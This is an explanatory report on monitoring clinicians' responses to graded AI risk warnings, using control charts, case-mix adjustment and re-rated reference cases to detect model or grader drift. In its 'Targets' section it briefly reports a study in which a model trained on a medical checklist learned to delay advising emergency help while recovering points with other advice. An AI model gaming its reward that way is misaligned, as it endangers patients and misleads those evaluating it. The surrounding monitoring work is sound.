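| Version of the model and its cut-offs | Matching a change in response to an update |
| When the warning appeared, and when someone opened it | Separating warnings that staff dismissed from ones they never saw |
| What staff did, and when | Response rate and time to action |
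| Reason for an override | Separating disagreement with the warning from a lack of staff |
| What happened to the patient | Observed rate for the level |
| Ward, shift and role of the operator | Finding groups that respond differently |

Penda, for example, kept adjusting its thresholds during the first month. Without a record of which version was in use, an analyst could not tell which definition of red a clinician was responding to.

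The log also needs a rule for what counts as one warning. With a system such as the New York model, which made a new prediction every half hour, each unbroken stretch of red should count as one warning.

If the log included a code for each operator, analysts could see whether a team's average response combines two groups that treat amber differently. They wouldn't need to know the operators' names.

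### Measures for each level

From such a log, a hospital can calculate how often each level appears, how often staff take the requested action in time, how long they usually take, which reasons they give for overrides, and how often the event follows. It should calculate these figures separately for each level. In this invented example, a hospital rates 10,000 patients in January and 10,000 in December, and amber requests a repeat measurement within the hour.

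| Level | Patients each month | Measured again within the hour, January | Measured again within the hour, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 92% | 91% |
| Amber | 550 | 70% | 10% |
| Green | 9,250 | 6% | 6% |

The overall share of patients measured again falls only from 11% to 8%, which might not worry anyone, but the gap between amber and green shrinks from 64 percentage points to 4. Nurses now treat amber almost exactly like green, so in practice the scale has one fewer level.

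Responses can change gradually from one degree of risk to the next. Seymour, Wally and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing*, studied a rule-based, non-AI alert at a large American health system. It appeared when someone prescribed an opioid or a sedative to a patient with risk factors such as an earlier overdose, and the prescriber could click "continue" or "cancel". Prescribers cancelled 16.9% of the time when the patient had one risk factor, 20.7% with two, 25.8% with three, 27.1% with four and 33.1% with five. The difference between three and four is small enough to be due to chance. If these had been five warning levels, it would have been hard to tell levels three and four apart from prescribers' responses.

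If nurses recheck amber patients much more often than green ones, that doesn't prove they are responding to the colour. Amber patients are sicker on average, so nurses would recheck them more often even without warnings. Comparing patients whose logged scores fall just either side of the cut-off can help show the colour's effect. If amber starts at 50, patients who score 49 and 50 are almost equally ill but get different colours. If nurses see only the colour, and recheck 24% of patients just below the cut-off and 25% of those just above it, the colour is making little difference, even if the overall gap between amber and green is large. A small hospital may have too few patients near the cut-off for this comparison.

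### Control charts

The share of red warnings that staff act on will vary from month to month even if nothing has changed. A control chart shows how much variation to expect from chance. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend such charts for medical AI. They distinguish common-cause variation, which is normal in a stable process, from special-cause variation, which means that something new has happened. They focus mainly on the model's accuracy, but the same charts can track how staff respond. Responses are quicker to track than patient outcomes, because a hospital knows within hours whether a nurse acted but may wait weeks to learn a patient's outcome.

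The simplest chart for yes-or-no data is the p-chart. It plots the share for each month and draws limits around the baseline:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the baseline share and n is the number of warnings in the month. Suppose staff normally act on 80% of red warnings, and the hospital would consider a fall to 65% serious. With 50 red warnings a month, the lower limit is about 63%, so a month at exactly 65% would not trigger a signal. But if the underlying share fell to 65%, some months would drop below the limit by chance, and the chart would detect the fall after two or three months on average, or about 130 warnings. False signals of a fall would occur in about one in 400 months.

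Seymour and colleagues used p-charts to track the opioid alert from 2016 to mid-2019, with 2016 as the baseline. The share of alerts that led to a "cancel" was above the baseline from early 2017 until May 2018, then returned to about its starting level. Because the rise began before the hospital group added features to the alert in March and October 2017, the researchers attributed it to other influences, such as growing awareness of the opioid crisis.

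They also charted what happened after the click. In November 2017, the share of alerts that ended with no prescription fell substantially, while the share in which prescribers cancelled and then prescribed something anyway stayed above its baseline. The combined share did not show this difference. Because there were about 13,000 alerts a month on average, the limits were only about one percentage point either side of the baseline. At that volume, a chart will flag many changes that are real but too small to matter.

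### The CUSUM chart

A p-chart limit applies to each month separately, so a modest but lasting fall can go undetected for some time. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from one warning to the next. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. For red warnings that staff normally act on 80% of the time, where a fall to 65% matters, it becomes:

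new sum = old sum + W, or 0 if that would be negative

W = ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20), about +0.56, if staff did not act

W = ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80), about −0.21, if staff acted

The weights reflect how strongly each response points to a fall. Staff leave 20% of red warnings unanswered before the fall and 35% after it. An unanswered warning is therefore 1.75 times as probable after the fall, and its weight is the natural logarithm of 1.75, which is 0.56. Without the floor at zero, a good year could offset a later decline and hide it.

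Suppose the sum is at zero and staff act on two red warnings, miss one, act on one and then miss two. The sum goes 0, 0, 0.56, 0.35, 0.91, 1.47. The chart signals when the sum reaches a limit the hospital has chosen. With a limit of 3, six missed warnings in a row would be enough to cause a signal. More often, the sum climbs gradually, as it tends to do whenever staff act on fewer than about 73% of red warnings.

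At a response rate of 65%, the chart takes an average of about 39 warnings to signal the fall, starting from zero. Without the floor, the sum would rise by an average of about 0.06 per warning, and dividing 3 by 0.06 gives an estimate of about 50 warnings. The chart signals sooner than this because the floor stops the sum from going negative when staff happen to answer several warnings in a row.

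A higher limit means fewer false signals but a longer delay.

| Limit | Red warnings before the chart signals a real fall | Red warnings between false signals | With 50 red warnings a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 39 | about 420 | Detects the fall in 3 to 4 weeks; false signal every 8 months |
| 4 | about 55 | about 1,270 | Detects it in 5 weeks; false signal every 2 years |
| 5 | about 71 | about 3,600 | Detects it in 6 weeks; false signal every 6 years |

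These are averages, and a particular signal may come much sooner or later. The right limit depends on what the hospital does after a signal. If a senior nurse spends ten minutes talking to the ward, a false signal every eight months takes up very little time. If the hospital responds by retraining everyone, it should choose a higher limit.

The CUSUM chart is faster partly because it gives more false signals than the p-chart. Raising its limit to about 6.7 would make false signals as rare as the p-chart's, and it would still detect the fall after about 100 warnings, compared with 130 for the p-chart.

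The calculation assumes that responses are independent of each other. On a ward, a single short-staffed night might leave four red warnings unanswered and push the sum up by more than 2. Before concluding that red has lost its meaning, someone should check whether the missed warnings all come from the same night. The chart is designed to detect a fall in response. A second sum can detect a rise, for example if nurses begin to call the emergency team for amber patients.

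### Sites with few red warnings

A ward with five red warnings a month would need about eight months to collect 39 of them. With two a month it would need more than a year and a half, and by then an update might have replaced the model. A monthly p-chart is no better, because with two warnings the response rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Benneyan (2008) suggests that when events are rare, hospitals should record the number of cases or the time between one event and the next instead of a monthly rate. For example, if staff act on 98% of red warnings, a hospital could count the warnings from each missed warning to the next. The count would average 50, and the average would drop to 20 if the response rate fell to 95%. This makes better use of scarce data, but the hospital still has only a few missed warnings to judge from.

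Combining data from several wards provides more warnings to study but can hide changes in individual wards. The Danish medical and surgical wards had different ideas of which scores were high, and a combined rate for two such wards could stay level while one got worse and the other improved. Planted cases would also supply more warnings, but they can change how staff respond to real ones. A ward with one or two red warnings a month would probably learn more by asking its nurses what red means.

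Comparisons between hospitals are also harder because larger hospitals have more false signals. With a limit of 3, a hospital with 600 red warnings a year would have a false signal about every eight months, and one with 60 about every seven years. The larger hospital would seem to have more trouble even if its staff were just as reliable. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, which applies CUSUM charts to hospital data, stresses that a fair comparison must account for how many patients each hospital treats. One solution is to give each hospital its own limit, so that all have the same chance of a false signal in a year.

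*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* deals with a similar problem. It compares charts for checking whether doctors follow guidelines on when to order scans, in practices that see different numbers of patients. One chart, a CUSUM, is updated after every patient, so a small practice can add each case as it comes instead of calculating a rate from a handful of them.

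### When the baseline has already diverged

All of these charts compare current responses with a baseline. If staff were already ignoring a warning when the hospital measured the baseline, ignoring it will look normal.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, from January to June 2023. These were reminders and safety alerts, not graded AI warnings. The researchers counted an override whenever a user saw an alert and did not accept or acknowledge it. Eleven of the alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of those 11 had stable trends, and staff overrode these eight 95.0% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the alerts outside the top 11.

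The most common of the eight alerts reminded staff that nobody had verified which medicines a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action on it 299,523 times. A panel of the hospital's experts said it appears when doctors open the medicines list before the pharmacists have finished their part. Staff overrode another alert, about suicidal thoughts, 98% of the time. The panel pointed out that a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list could trigger it, whatever the reason for admission, and that it offered nurses no action to take. Four of the eight alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements.

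A p-chart based on those six months would have shown a flat line near 95% and no signal. A CUSUM chart would have missed the problem too. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* explains that the log-likelihood version tests whether results are consistent with a chosen reference rate. If the reference is that staff act on 5% of alerts, a result of 5% counts as satisfactory. Woodall, writing about control charts in health care, describes an initial phase before monitoring, in which analysts check that past data are stable and estimate the normal values. These alerts could pass this check because the staff's response was stable.

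Al Wahsh and colleagues don't report how staff responded when the alerts were new. Staff may have dismissed the alerts from the first day, or they may have taken them seriously at first and learned to dismiss them. In the second case, the alerts' meaning drifted before the study began.

Overrides of the other three of the 11 alerts increased sharply during the study. Staff overrode these alerts 95.3% of the time on average, which leaves little room for a sharp rise in the rate, so the alerts had probably begun to appear more often. One, for patients without the right isolation precautions, surged in April 2023, around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. A search for sudden changes alone would have missed the other eight alerts. The researchers found those by also ranking alerts by their total number of overrides, which any hospital can do.

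Statistical methods are much better at finding sudden faults. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes a comparison of six such methods on four clinical decision support systems, in which every method found the known malfunctions.

Updating the baseline continually can make slow drift even harder to see. *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics* used charts to detect when radiotherapy machines were out of service, comparing each day with the previous 45 so that the limits would follow gradual changes in the clinics' schedules. That makes sense for machines that are either running or not. But if the response rate to red warnings fell by one percentage point a month, from 80% to 65%, a 45-day baseline would never be much more than a point above the current rate. The chart would probably show nothing unusual in all 15 months.

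A better approach is to add a line showing the response rate that the specification calls for. If the manual asks nurses to act on every red warning, and the hospital accepts that they will have a good reason not to in one case out of ten, the line goes at 90%. A stable response rate of 5% would then appear far below the line.

Hospitals should also start logging on the first day. The doctors in Seoul overrode more medication alerts after about a year, so anyone who started a chart in the second year would have taken the higher override rate as normal. But the first weeks are not always a good standard, as Penda's "left in red" rate improved most after coaching.

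### Clicks and overrides

The option staff click does not always show what they go on to do. Prescribers in the study by Seymour and colleagues clicked "cancel" in 100,301 of the 555,626 encounters with an alert, or 18.1%. The patient ended up with no opioid or sedative prescription in only 38,020 of these. In the rest, the prescriber went on to order one. Some may have chosen a lower dose or a different drug, and others may have re-entered the same prescription, but the system recorded too little about the cancelled orders to tell. The alert therefore stopped a prescription in about 7% of encounters, and may have improved one in up to another 11%.

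Clinicians also sometimes act on a warning after dismissing it. A Mayo Clinic doctor might dismiss the reminder about medicines and check the list ten minutes later, but the log would still show an override. Where possible, a hospital should count the action itself, such as a new blood pressure reading in the patient's record. Even that doesn't show that staff understood the warning, since a junior nurse may call the outreach team about every high score mainly to avoid a reprimand.

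A high override rate also doesn't prove that staff are making mistakes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one study, intensive-care staff overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and 88.8% of the overrides were appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about patients with kidney problems, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate. Staff therefore wrongly dismissed about 10% of the dose alerts and 55% of the kidney alerts, even though the dose alerts had the higher override rate. Different reviewers judged the two sets, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

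Staff's reasons for overriding warnings are useful but can be vague. Two of the most common in the review were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Staff may select "will monitor" because they plan to do so, or because it is the quickest way to close the window. An analyst can check by looking for a later test in the patient's record. A list of override reasons for graded warnings should also separate "wrong level for this patient" from "already being treated" and "nobody available", because only the first means that staff disagreed with the warning.

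### Targets

If managers reward staff for a good response rate, the rate becomes less informative. Penda's rankings, for example, gave clinicians a reason to write notes that would clear a red alert. Similarly, if a hospital rewards quick responses to red alerts, nurses may acknowledge them at once but visit the patient no sooner.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI models that grade other AI systems. In one study it cites, developers trained a model to collect points on a medical checklist. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding other advice. On physicians' criteria that were not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training.

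Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly review random samples of cases, and suggest using a CUSUM chart to track how often the clinicians disagree with the AI grader. A hospital could review its staff's responses in a similar way. A senior nurse might review 20 amber cases a month and judge whether each patient got suitable care, and the hospital would keep the result out of any ranking. Benneyan likewise argues for using such data to improve care, not to assign blame.

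### Outcomes that change when staff act

The log's outcomes are also hard to interpret because, as with delirium in Graz, a successful response can prevent the predicted event. Suppose half of red patients would deteriorate without help, and prompt action prevents half of those cases. If staff act on 80% of red warnings, 30% of red patients deteriorate, but if they act on only 65%, about 34% deteriorate. Red warnings would then appear to have become more accurate because staff were acting on fewer of them.

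Feng and colleagues argue that the more effective an AI system is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. Statistically, they consider it best to withhold predictions for a random group of patients, much as Penda did with its shadow group, but they question whether this is ethical once a tool is in routine use. Statistical corrections are possible without such a group, but they depend on strong assumptions remaining true throughout.

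### How common is monitoring after deployment?

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

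Hospitals report more monitoring than that figure suggests. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey in which 58.1% of hospitals with machine-learning or other predictive models said they evaluated and monitored them after deployment in 2024. This appears to count only hospitals that did so for all or most of their models. The earlier figure covers plans for individual products, while this one covers what hospitals say they do, so the two don't conflict. Hospital executives usually filled in the survey, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a yearly accuracy check to a live chart. Neither paper reports how many hospitals track how staff respond to each warning level.

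## How can one tell whether the model, the cases or the operators changed?

A control chart can show that nurses act on fewer red warnings than last year, but not why. The ward's patients may have changed, the model may have started giving red to milder cases, or the nurses may have started taking red less seriously. Retraining the nurses makes sense only in the last case. If an update has made red less accurate, retraining could do harm by pushing nurses to trust warnings they have good reason to doubt.

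Checking the patients first is easiest because the hospital's log already contains most of the necessary data. The hospital can then test the model and the nurses on a fixed set of past cases.

### Standardising for case mix

Nurses are more likely to act on a red warning when the patient is obviously very ill than when the patient only just qualifies for red. In this invented example, they act on 90% of clear red cases and 60% of borderline ones. Last year, two thirds of red cases were clear, so the overall rate was 80%:

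2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 60% = 80%

This year, only 40% are clear. If nurses treated each kind of patient exactly as before, the overall rate would fall to 72%:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%

The logged figure is 68%, a fall of 12 points. The change in the mix of cases accounts for 8 of those points, and the other 4 are still unexplained. Epidemiologists use the same kind of calculation, called standardisation, to compare death rates in towns whose residents differ in age.

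The remaining 4 points could come from either group of patients.

| | Clear cases acted on | Borderline cases acted on | Overall, this year's mix | Overall, last year's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses unchanged | 90% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Fewer responses to borderline cases | 90% | 53% | 68% | 78% |
| Fewer responses to clear cases | 80% | 60% | 68% | 73% |

The last row is much more worrying, because nurses would be failing to act on one in five obviously ill patients, twice as many as before. With this year's mix of patients, the overall rate is 68% either way, so the hospital should report the two groups separately.

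The gap could also be due to chance. Even if the hospital knew last year's rates exactly, it would need about 450 red warnings this year for a gap of 4 points to equal two standard errors. A ward with 50 red warnings a month would take nine months to collect that many.

The hospital should sort patients into clear and borderline by a measure the model doesn't produce, such as a score based on vital signs. If the hospital used the model's own score and an update raised every score, some borderline patients would count as clear, and nurses would seem to be neglecting clear cases.

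The mix of red cases depends on which patients the model rates red as well as on who is in the ward, so the 8 points don't necessarily come from a change in the ward's patients either. To tell the two apart, the hospital needs to look at everyone the model rates, including patients rated green. If the ward admits the same kinds of patients as before but the model rates more of the borderline ones red, the model is the more likely cause.

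Dolin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which cases can change. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the same inputs carry the same risk, for example when a ward starts to admit older patients. In label shift, the event becomes more or less common but patients who have it look the same as before, as in the earlier example where the base rate halved. ("Label" here means the outcome, not the warning level.) In concept drift, the same inputs carry a different risk, perhaps because a new treatment prevents many patients from deteriorating.

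Concept drift is the easiest of these to mistake for a problem with staff. If patients with the same vital signs are now safer, nurses who respond to them less often may be right, but the case-mix calculation would show only that the nurses had changed, so the hospital has to compare outcomes as well. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for label shift first, then for concept drift if there is no label shift. They consider it an open problem to distinguish the two when both occur.

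### Rating the same cases again

To test the model, a hospital can save the records of, say, 100 past patients, along with the warning level the model gave each one and the level experts consider correct. It then runs these reference cases through the current model at intervals. The saved records don't change, so if a patient who used to get amber now gets red, the cause must be in the system.

Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) tested this idea on language models that grade other AI systems' answers. If the grades fall, the answers may have become worse or the grader stricter. Li kept 200 human-rated answers and had the current grader re-score one of them for every five new answers.

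In one test, Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. The method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, and raised no alarm in the other ten. On the first dataset, it typically needed about 100 re-scorings. With only 50 reference answers and one re-scoring for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

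In another test, Li kept the same model but told it to choose the lower grade when in doubt. The grades fell, which could set off the ordinary alarm for worse answers. Li's rule therefore waits after that alarm to check the reference answers for a change in the grader. With a wait of 300 new answers, the rule correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. With a wait of 50, it was correct in only 91 of 120 runs on the first dataset. A hospital should likewise re-rate its reference cases before attributing a signal to its patients or staff.

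Many ordinary risk models always give the same score to the same inputs, so even one changed score proves that something in the system has changed. Language models can give different scores from run to run, so a hospital needs enough cases to distinguish a real shift from noise. Testing too often also produces false alarms. Li found that the common practice of repeating a standard significance test after each new observation gave false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset when nothing had changed. Even monthly testing at the usual 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

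The reference set should also include many cases near the cut-offs. If red starts at 80 and an update lowers every score by 5, only patients who used to score from 80 to 84 lose their red warning. A set of only very sick and very healthy patients would show no change in colour. The hospital should save the scores as well as the levels, because the scores would show the drop even where the colour stays the same.

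#### Adding the operators

Li tested only models, but a hospital could give its nurses the same reference cases and ask what they would do and how soon. Each case should keep its original colour, because if nurses saw the current model's colour, an update to the model could change their answers even if they interpreted every colour as before.

| Model's levels | Nurses' responses | Likely explanation |
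|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Neither has changed on these cases, so the cause may be the mix of patients, staffing or the data reaching the model |
| Changed | Same | The boundary between levels has moved, and nurses still respond to each colour as before |
| Same | Changed | Nurses interpret the colour, or the patients, differently |
| Changed | Changed | There were two separate changes, or nurses have adapted to the new model |

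When only the nurses' responses have changed, the hospital can also show them some cases without a colour, provided it did so in the first round too. If nurses now wait longer to check a patient marked amber, but would check the same patient as soon as before if they saw no colour, amber itself has probably lost some of its meaning. If they wait longer in both situations, they have changed their view of such patients.

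Staff turnover can look like drift, so the hospital should compare responses between rounds only for nurses who took part in both. Nurses may also remember cases from the first round, which is a reason to leave several months between rounds.

In the worked example, the reference cases could also help explain the 8 points. If the current model gives red to many patients who used to get amber, at least some of the extra borderline cases come from the model. The hospital in Seoul could have tested its medication alerts similarly, by running one fixed set of prescriptions through each monthly rule update.

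### Why the boundary between levels moves

The simplest reason is a new threshold. If a hospital lowers the cut-off for red from 80 to 75, patients who score 75 to 79 move from amber to red, although neither they nor the model has changed.

A model update can have the same effect even if the threshold stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The average score shifted by between 19 and 133 points in all five pairs of older and newer models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. If the pass mark were 600, an essay that used to get 700 would now typically fail.

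The two Claude versions agreed about equally well with human scores on which essays were better (correlations of 0.51 and 0.53), so someone who checked only the ranking would have missed the shift. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts, but the fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100 essays.

Updates don't always change a model's accuracy measurably. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax language model, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But two versions with the same accuracy can still rate cases differently. If each is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, they could disagree on as many as 30 of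 them.

A hospital may not know that its model has been updated, because a vendor can change the underlying model and keep the product's name, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out. The hospital may also be unable to run the old version for comparison. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to one of the 12 models. The hospital therefore needs to save the model's ratings of the reference cases while it still has access to that version.

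When a language model sets the levels, editing its instructions can also move the boundary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used language models to check possible errors in medical notes written by AI. Under a strict instruction to reject any supposed error if it could reasonably defend the note, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of the supposed errors. Under a lenient instruction, the same model confirmed 79.0% of them from the same evidence. Most edits will have smaller effects, because these two instructions were meant to differ, but the meaning of "confirmed error" clearly depended on the instruction.

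An edit to a model's prompt that seems harmless can change the levels it assigns. In *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), five language models assigned emergency patients to five levels of urgency, using short descriptions drawn from a Boston hospital's records. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered Gemini 3 Flash's exact agreement with the hospital's levels from 44.3% to 17.8%, but DeepSeek V3.1's only from 36.4% to 34.9%. Gemini's levels then had almost no relation to the hospital's, a result extreme enough to suggest that software may have misread some of the longer answers. But it makes no difference to someone receiving the levels whether the model or the software around it is at fault.

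### How stable are language models' severity ratings?

A model that rates the same case differently each time makes a poor reference. Developers often try to prevent this by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. However, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that answers can still vary because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes to the provider's equipment and unannounced updates. It recommends repeating identical requests and testing different wordings.

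Some systems answer consistently when the same request is repeated. Young and Matthews ran 500 cases through Gemini 3 Flash twice, and 0.4% of the levels changed. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a medical triage system that follows written guidelines gave the correct level in all ten runs for 47 of 50 scenarios. A comparison system that searched the web changed its answer at least once in 13 of the 50, perhaps because it found different pages each time.

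Consistent ratings can still depend on details that shouldn't matter. Young and Matthews also compared pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. They did not repeat identical requests with those two models, so some of the changes may be random. Averaging several answers would reduce random variation, but Sunkavalli found with essays that it doesn't correct a model that is consistently too strict.

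#### Agreement between models

Different models can also disagree about severity, and the extent of their disagreement depends on what they are rating. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), three language models rated 1,200 AI answers to patients' questions. They scored each answer from 0 to 5 in six categories, based on how much harm it could do if the patient acted on it. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

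| Category | Agreement on severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs not to combine | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-risk medicines | 0.19 |

Doshi attributes the low values to categories that require clinical judgement. The models had a list of high-risk medicines, but they also had to distinguish advice about a medicine from a mere mention of it, and their outputs often differed on whether the category applied at all. The figures suggest that when a hospital replaces one model with another, the levels that depend on such judgements are the most likely to shift. They don't show whether any one model is stable over time.

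#### The weather study

A model's ratings also depend on the information it receives. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested an assistant that tells people how to prepare for bad weather. The assistant uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the danger as none, minor, moderate, severe or extreme. Fadurudeen saved 69 cases with real alerts from the US National Weather Service and replayed them under different conditions.

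| Official alerts supplied | Prompt | Exact match with official severity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The assistant's own | 86.7% |
| Yes | Neutral | 53.0% |
| No | Neutral | 23.9% |

With the neutral prompt, supplying the alerts more than doubled the share of exact matches. The alerts included the official severity, so the model could have matched it every time by copying it, but it gave a different level in nearly half the cases. It did so less often when it also had the assistant's own prompt, so the prompt mattered about as much as the alerts.

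Fadurudeen also tested 32 cases with no active alert. With access to alert data and the neutral prompt, the model rated 28 of them above "none", nearly always as "minor". This fell to 10 when the prompt included one more sentence, which told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. But removing the same sentence from the assistant's own prompt raised the number only from 0 to 1. Since the effect of a sentence depends on the rest of the prompt, developers can't judge an edit by reading it and should re-run the reference cases after each one. The study covers one model and a few days in October, and Fadurudeen built the assistant, but all the comparisons used the same saved cases.

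The results also suggest that testing the model on saved cases can miss a failed input. If the live feed of alerts fails, the model will rate new cases very differently, but it will rate the saved cases as before because they already contain their alerts. It would then look as if the weather had changed. In a hospital, the same could happen if blood results stopped reaching the model, so staff should also check how often each input is missing.

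### What the method cannot separate

Reference cases become dated. If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, the experts' old ratings may no longer be correct, and a model that follows the new definition will seem to have drifted. Abou Mrad and colleagues also note that fixed cases can't show whether a model is reliable on current patients, so clinicians still need to review new cases. A hospital could replace a few reference cases each year and keep the rest for comparison.

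More than one thing can also change at once. In half of Li's runs with the stricter grader, the answers themselves had also become worse. Li's rule is to attribute the alarms to the grader whenever both go off close together, because a changed grader makes the other alarm unreliable. Finding that the model changed therefore doesn't rule out a change in the cases or the operators, and the hospital has to check them again once it has corrected the model.

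The source of a change is hardest to identify when the model and its operators adapt to each other. Penda's clinicians, for example, learned to avoid red alerts, apparently by writing fuller notes. Re-rating old notes would have made the model seem unchanged and the new cases seem less serious, when the clinicians had actually changed how they wrote notes in response to the model.

Retraining can add a second loop. Suppose nurses ignore amber warnings for a certain kind of patient, and developers train the next version on records of which warnings nurses acted on. The new version may give those patients green. Nurses will then see even less reason to worry about them, and their responses will agree with the model's levels. Reference cases from before the loop began would show that both the model and the nurses had changed, and dated logs might show which changed first. They can't show how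 much of the later change came from the model and how much from the nurses, because each change helped cause the next. Introducing the new version on randomly chosen wards and keeping the old one on the others could measure the total effect of the update, including how nurses adapt to it, but it wouldn't divide that effect between the model and the nurses.

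## What brings use and definition back together?

Once a hospital knows whether the model, the cases or the nurses have changed, it must still choose a remedy. The best evidence on remedies comes from a field experiment in child protection and an experiment with chess players, but neither began with a warning level whose meaning had drifted.

| What has diverged | Remedy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
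| The observed rate no longer matches the manual | Adjust the threshold or the model, or correct the manual's figure | The developer and the hospital's safety committee |
| Operators have moved away from a definition that still works well | Change the display, the training or the workload | Managers, together with the operators |
| Operators' interpretation works better than the definition | Rewrite the definition | Whoever is responsible for the level on every ward that uses it |

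Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, which helps to assign these decisions. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people study many cases together and change the model, the task or the organisation. In compliance oversight, someone enforces regulations and contracts. A nurse who overrides one amber warning is exercising real-time oversight. Changing what amber means for everyone is a systemic decision, and a ward shouldn't make it alone, because its patients move to other wards.

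Whoever decides to change a warning's definition should record the old and new definitions, the evidence, the date and the model version. Otherwise, an analyst reading the logs a year later could mistake a planned change for drift.

### Adjusting the threshold

In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the event became half as common, and the share of red warnings that were right fell from 50% to about 33%. The hospital could raise the threshold for red until half of red warnings are right again. Suppose a higher threshold gives red to 40 events and 40 non-events, instead of 50 and 101. Red then means what it did before, and staff have 71 fewer red warnings to answer, but ten patients who will deteriorate now get amber instead of red.

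If amber brings help too late for those ten, and a missed event is 20 times as bad as a wasted visit, the change does as much harm as 200 wasted visits and prevents only 61. The hospital would do better to keep the threshold and change the manual's "one in two" to "one in three". A higher threshold makes more sense if staff can't keep up with 151 red warnings. If the model has become worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones, neither option is enough, and the developers have to repair it.

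Some warnings are technically correct but useless to the person who receives them. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), a guide to alarms in US air traffic control, cites an estimate that controllers handling aircraft between airports did not need to intervene after 62% of alerts about converging aircraft and 91% of alerts about low altitude. Sometimes the controller has already planned a response that the software hasn't detected. A higher threshold would suit those cases but would also delay the alerts that controllers do need.

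Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend a snooze function for some alerts. The controller can silence the alert, which returns after a set time or if the danger grows. A hospital could give nurses a similar button for patients who are already receiving treatment. The button would spare nurses repeated warnings, and the log would separate these cases from false alarms.

### Changing the display, the training or the workload

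If nurses have come to treat amber as harmless, the right response depends on why. Training on what amber means will not help a nurse who leaves amber patients alone for lack of time. In the network-security exercise with students, removing irrelevant alerts nearly doubled the share of groups that reported an attack behind a red alert, even though the red alert itself was unchanged.

The evidence for training is harder to interpret. Penda's clinicians left fewer visits in red after coaching, but the coaching came with rankings and began soon after technical repairs. The climate and intelligence studies show that displaying numbers beside words brings readers closer to the official meaning, though many still misinterpret the words.

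Operators can also help redesign a warning. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin interview air traffic controllers about 15 properties of a signal, such as how urgent it should seem, who should receive it and whether they can silence it. Designers then build a prototype and revise it with the controllers several times. The team used this method to develop an alarm for microbursts, sudden downdraughts that endanger aircraft near the ground. The choices of a small group from the controllers' union matched those of a large sample at a national meeting. A few operators can therefore represent their colleagues' preferences, but the match doesn't show that controllers understand the new alarm better or respond to it faster.

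### A child-protection display with a probability for every score

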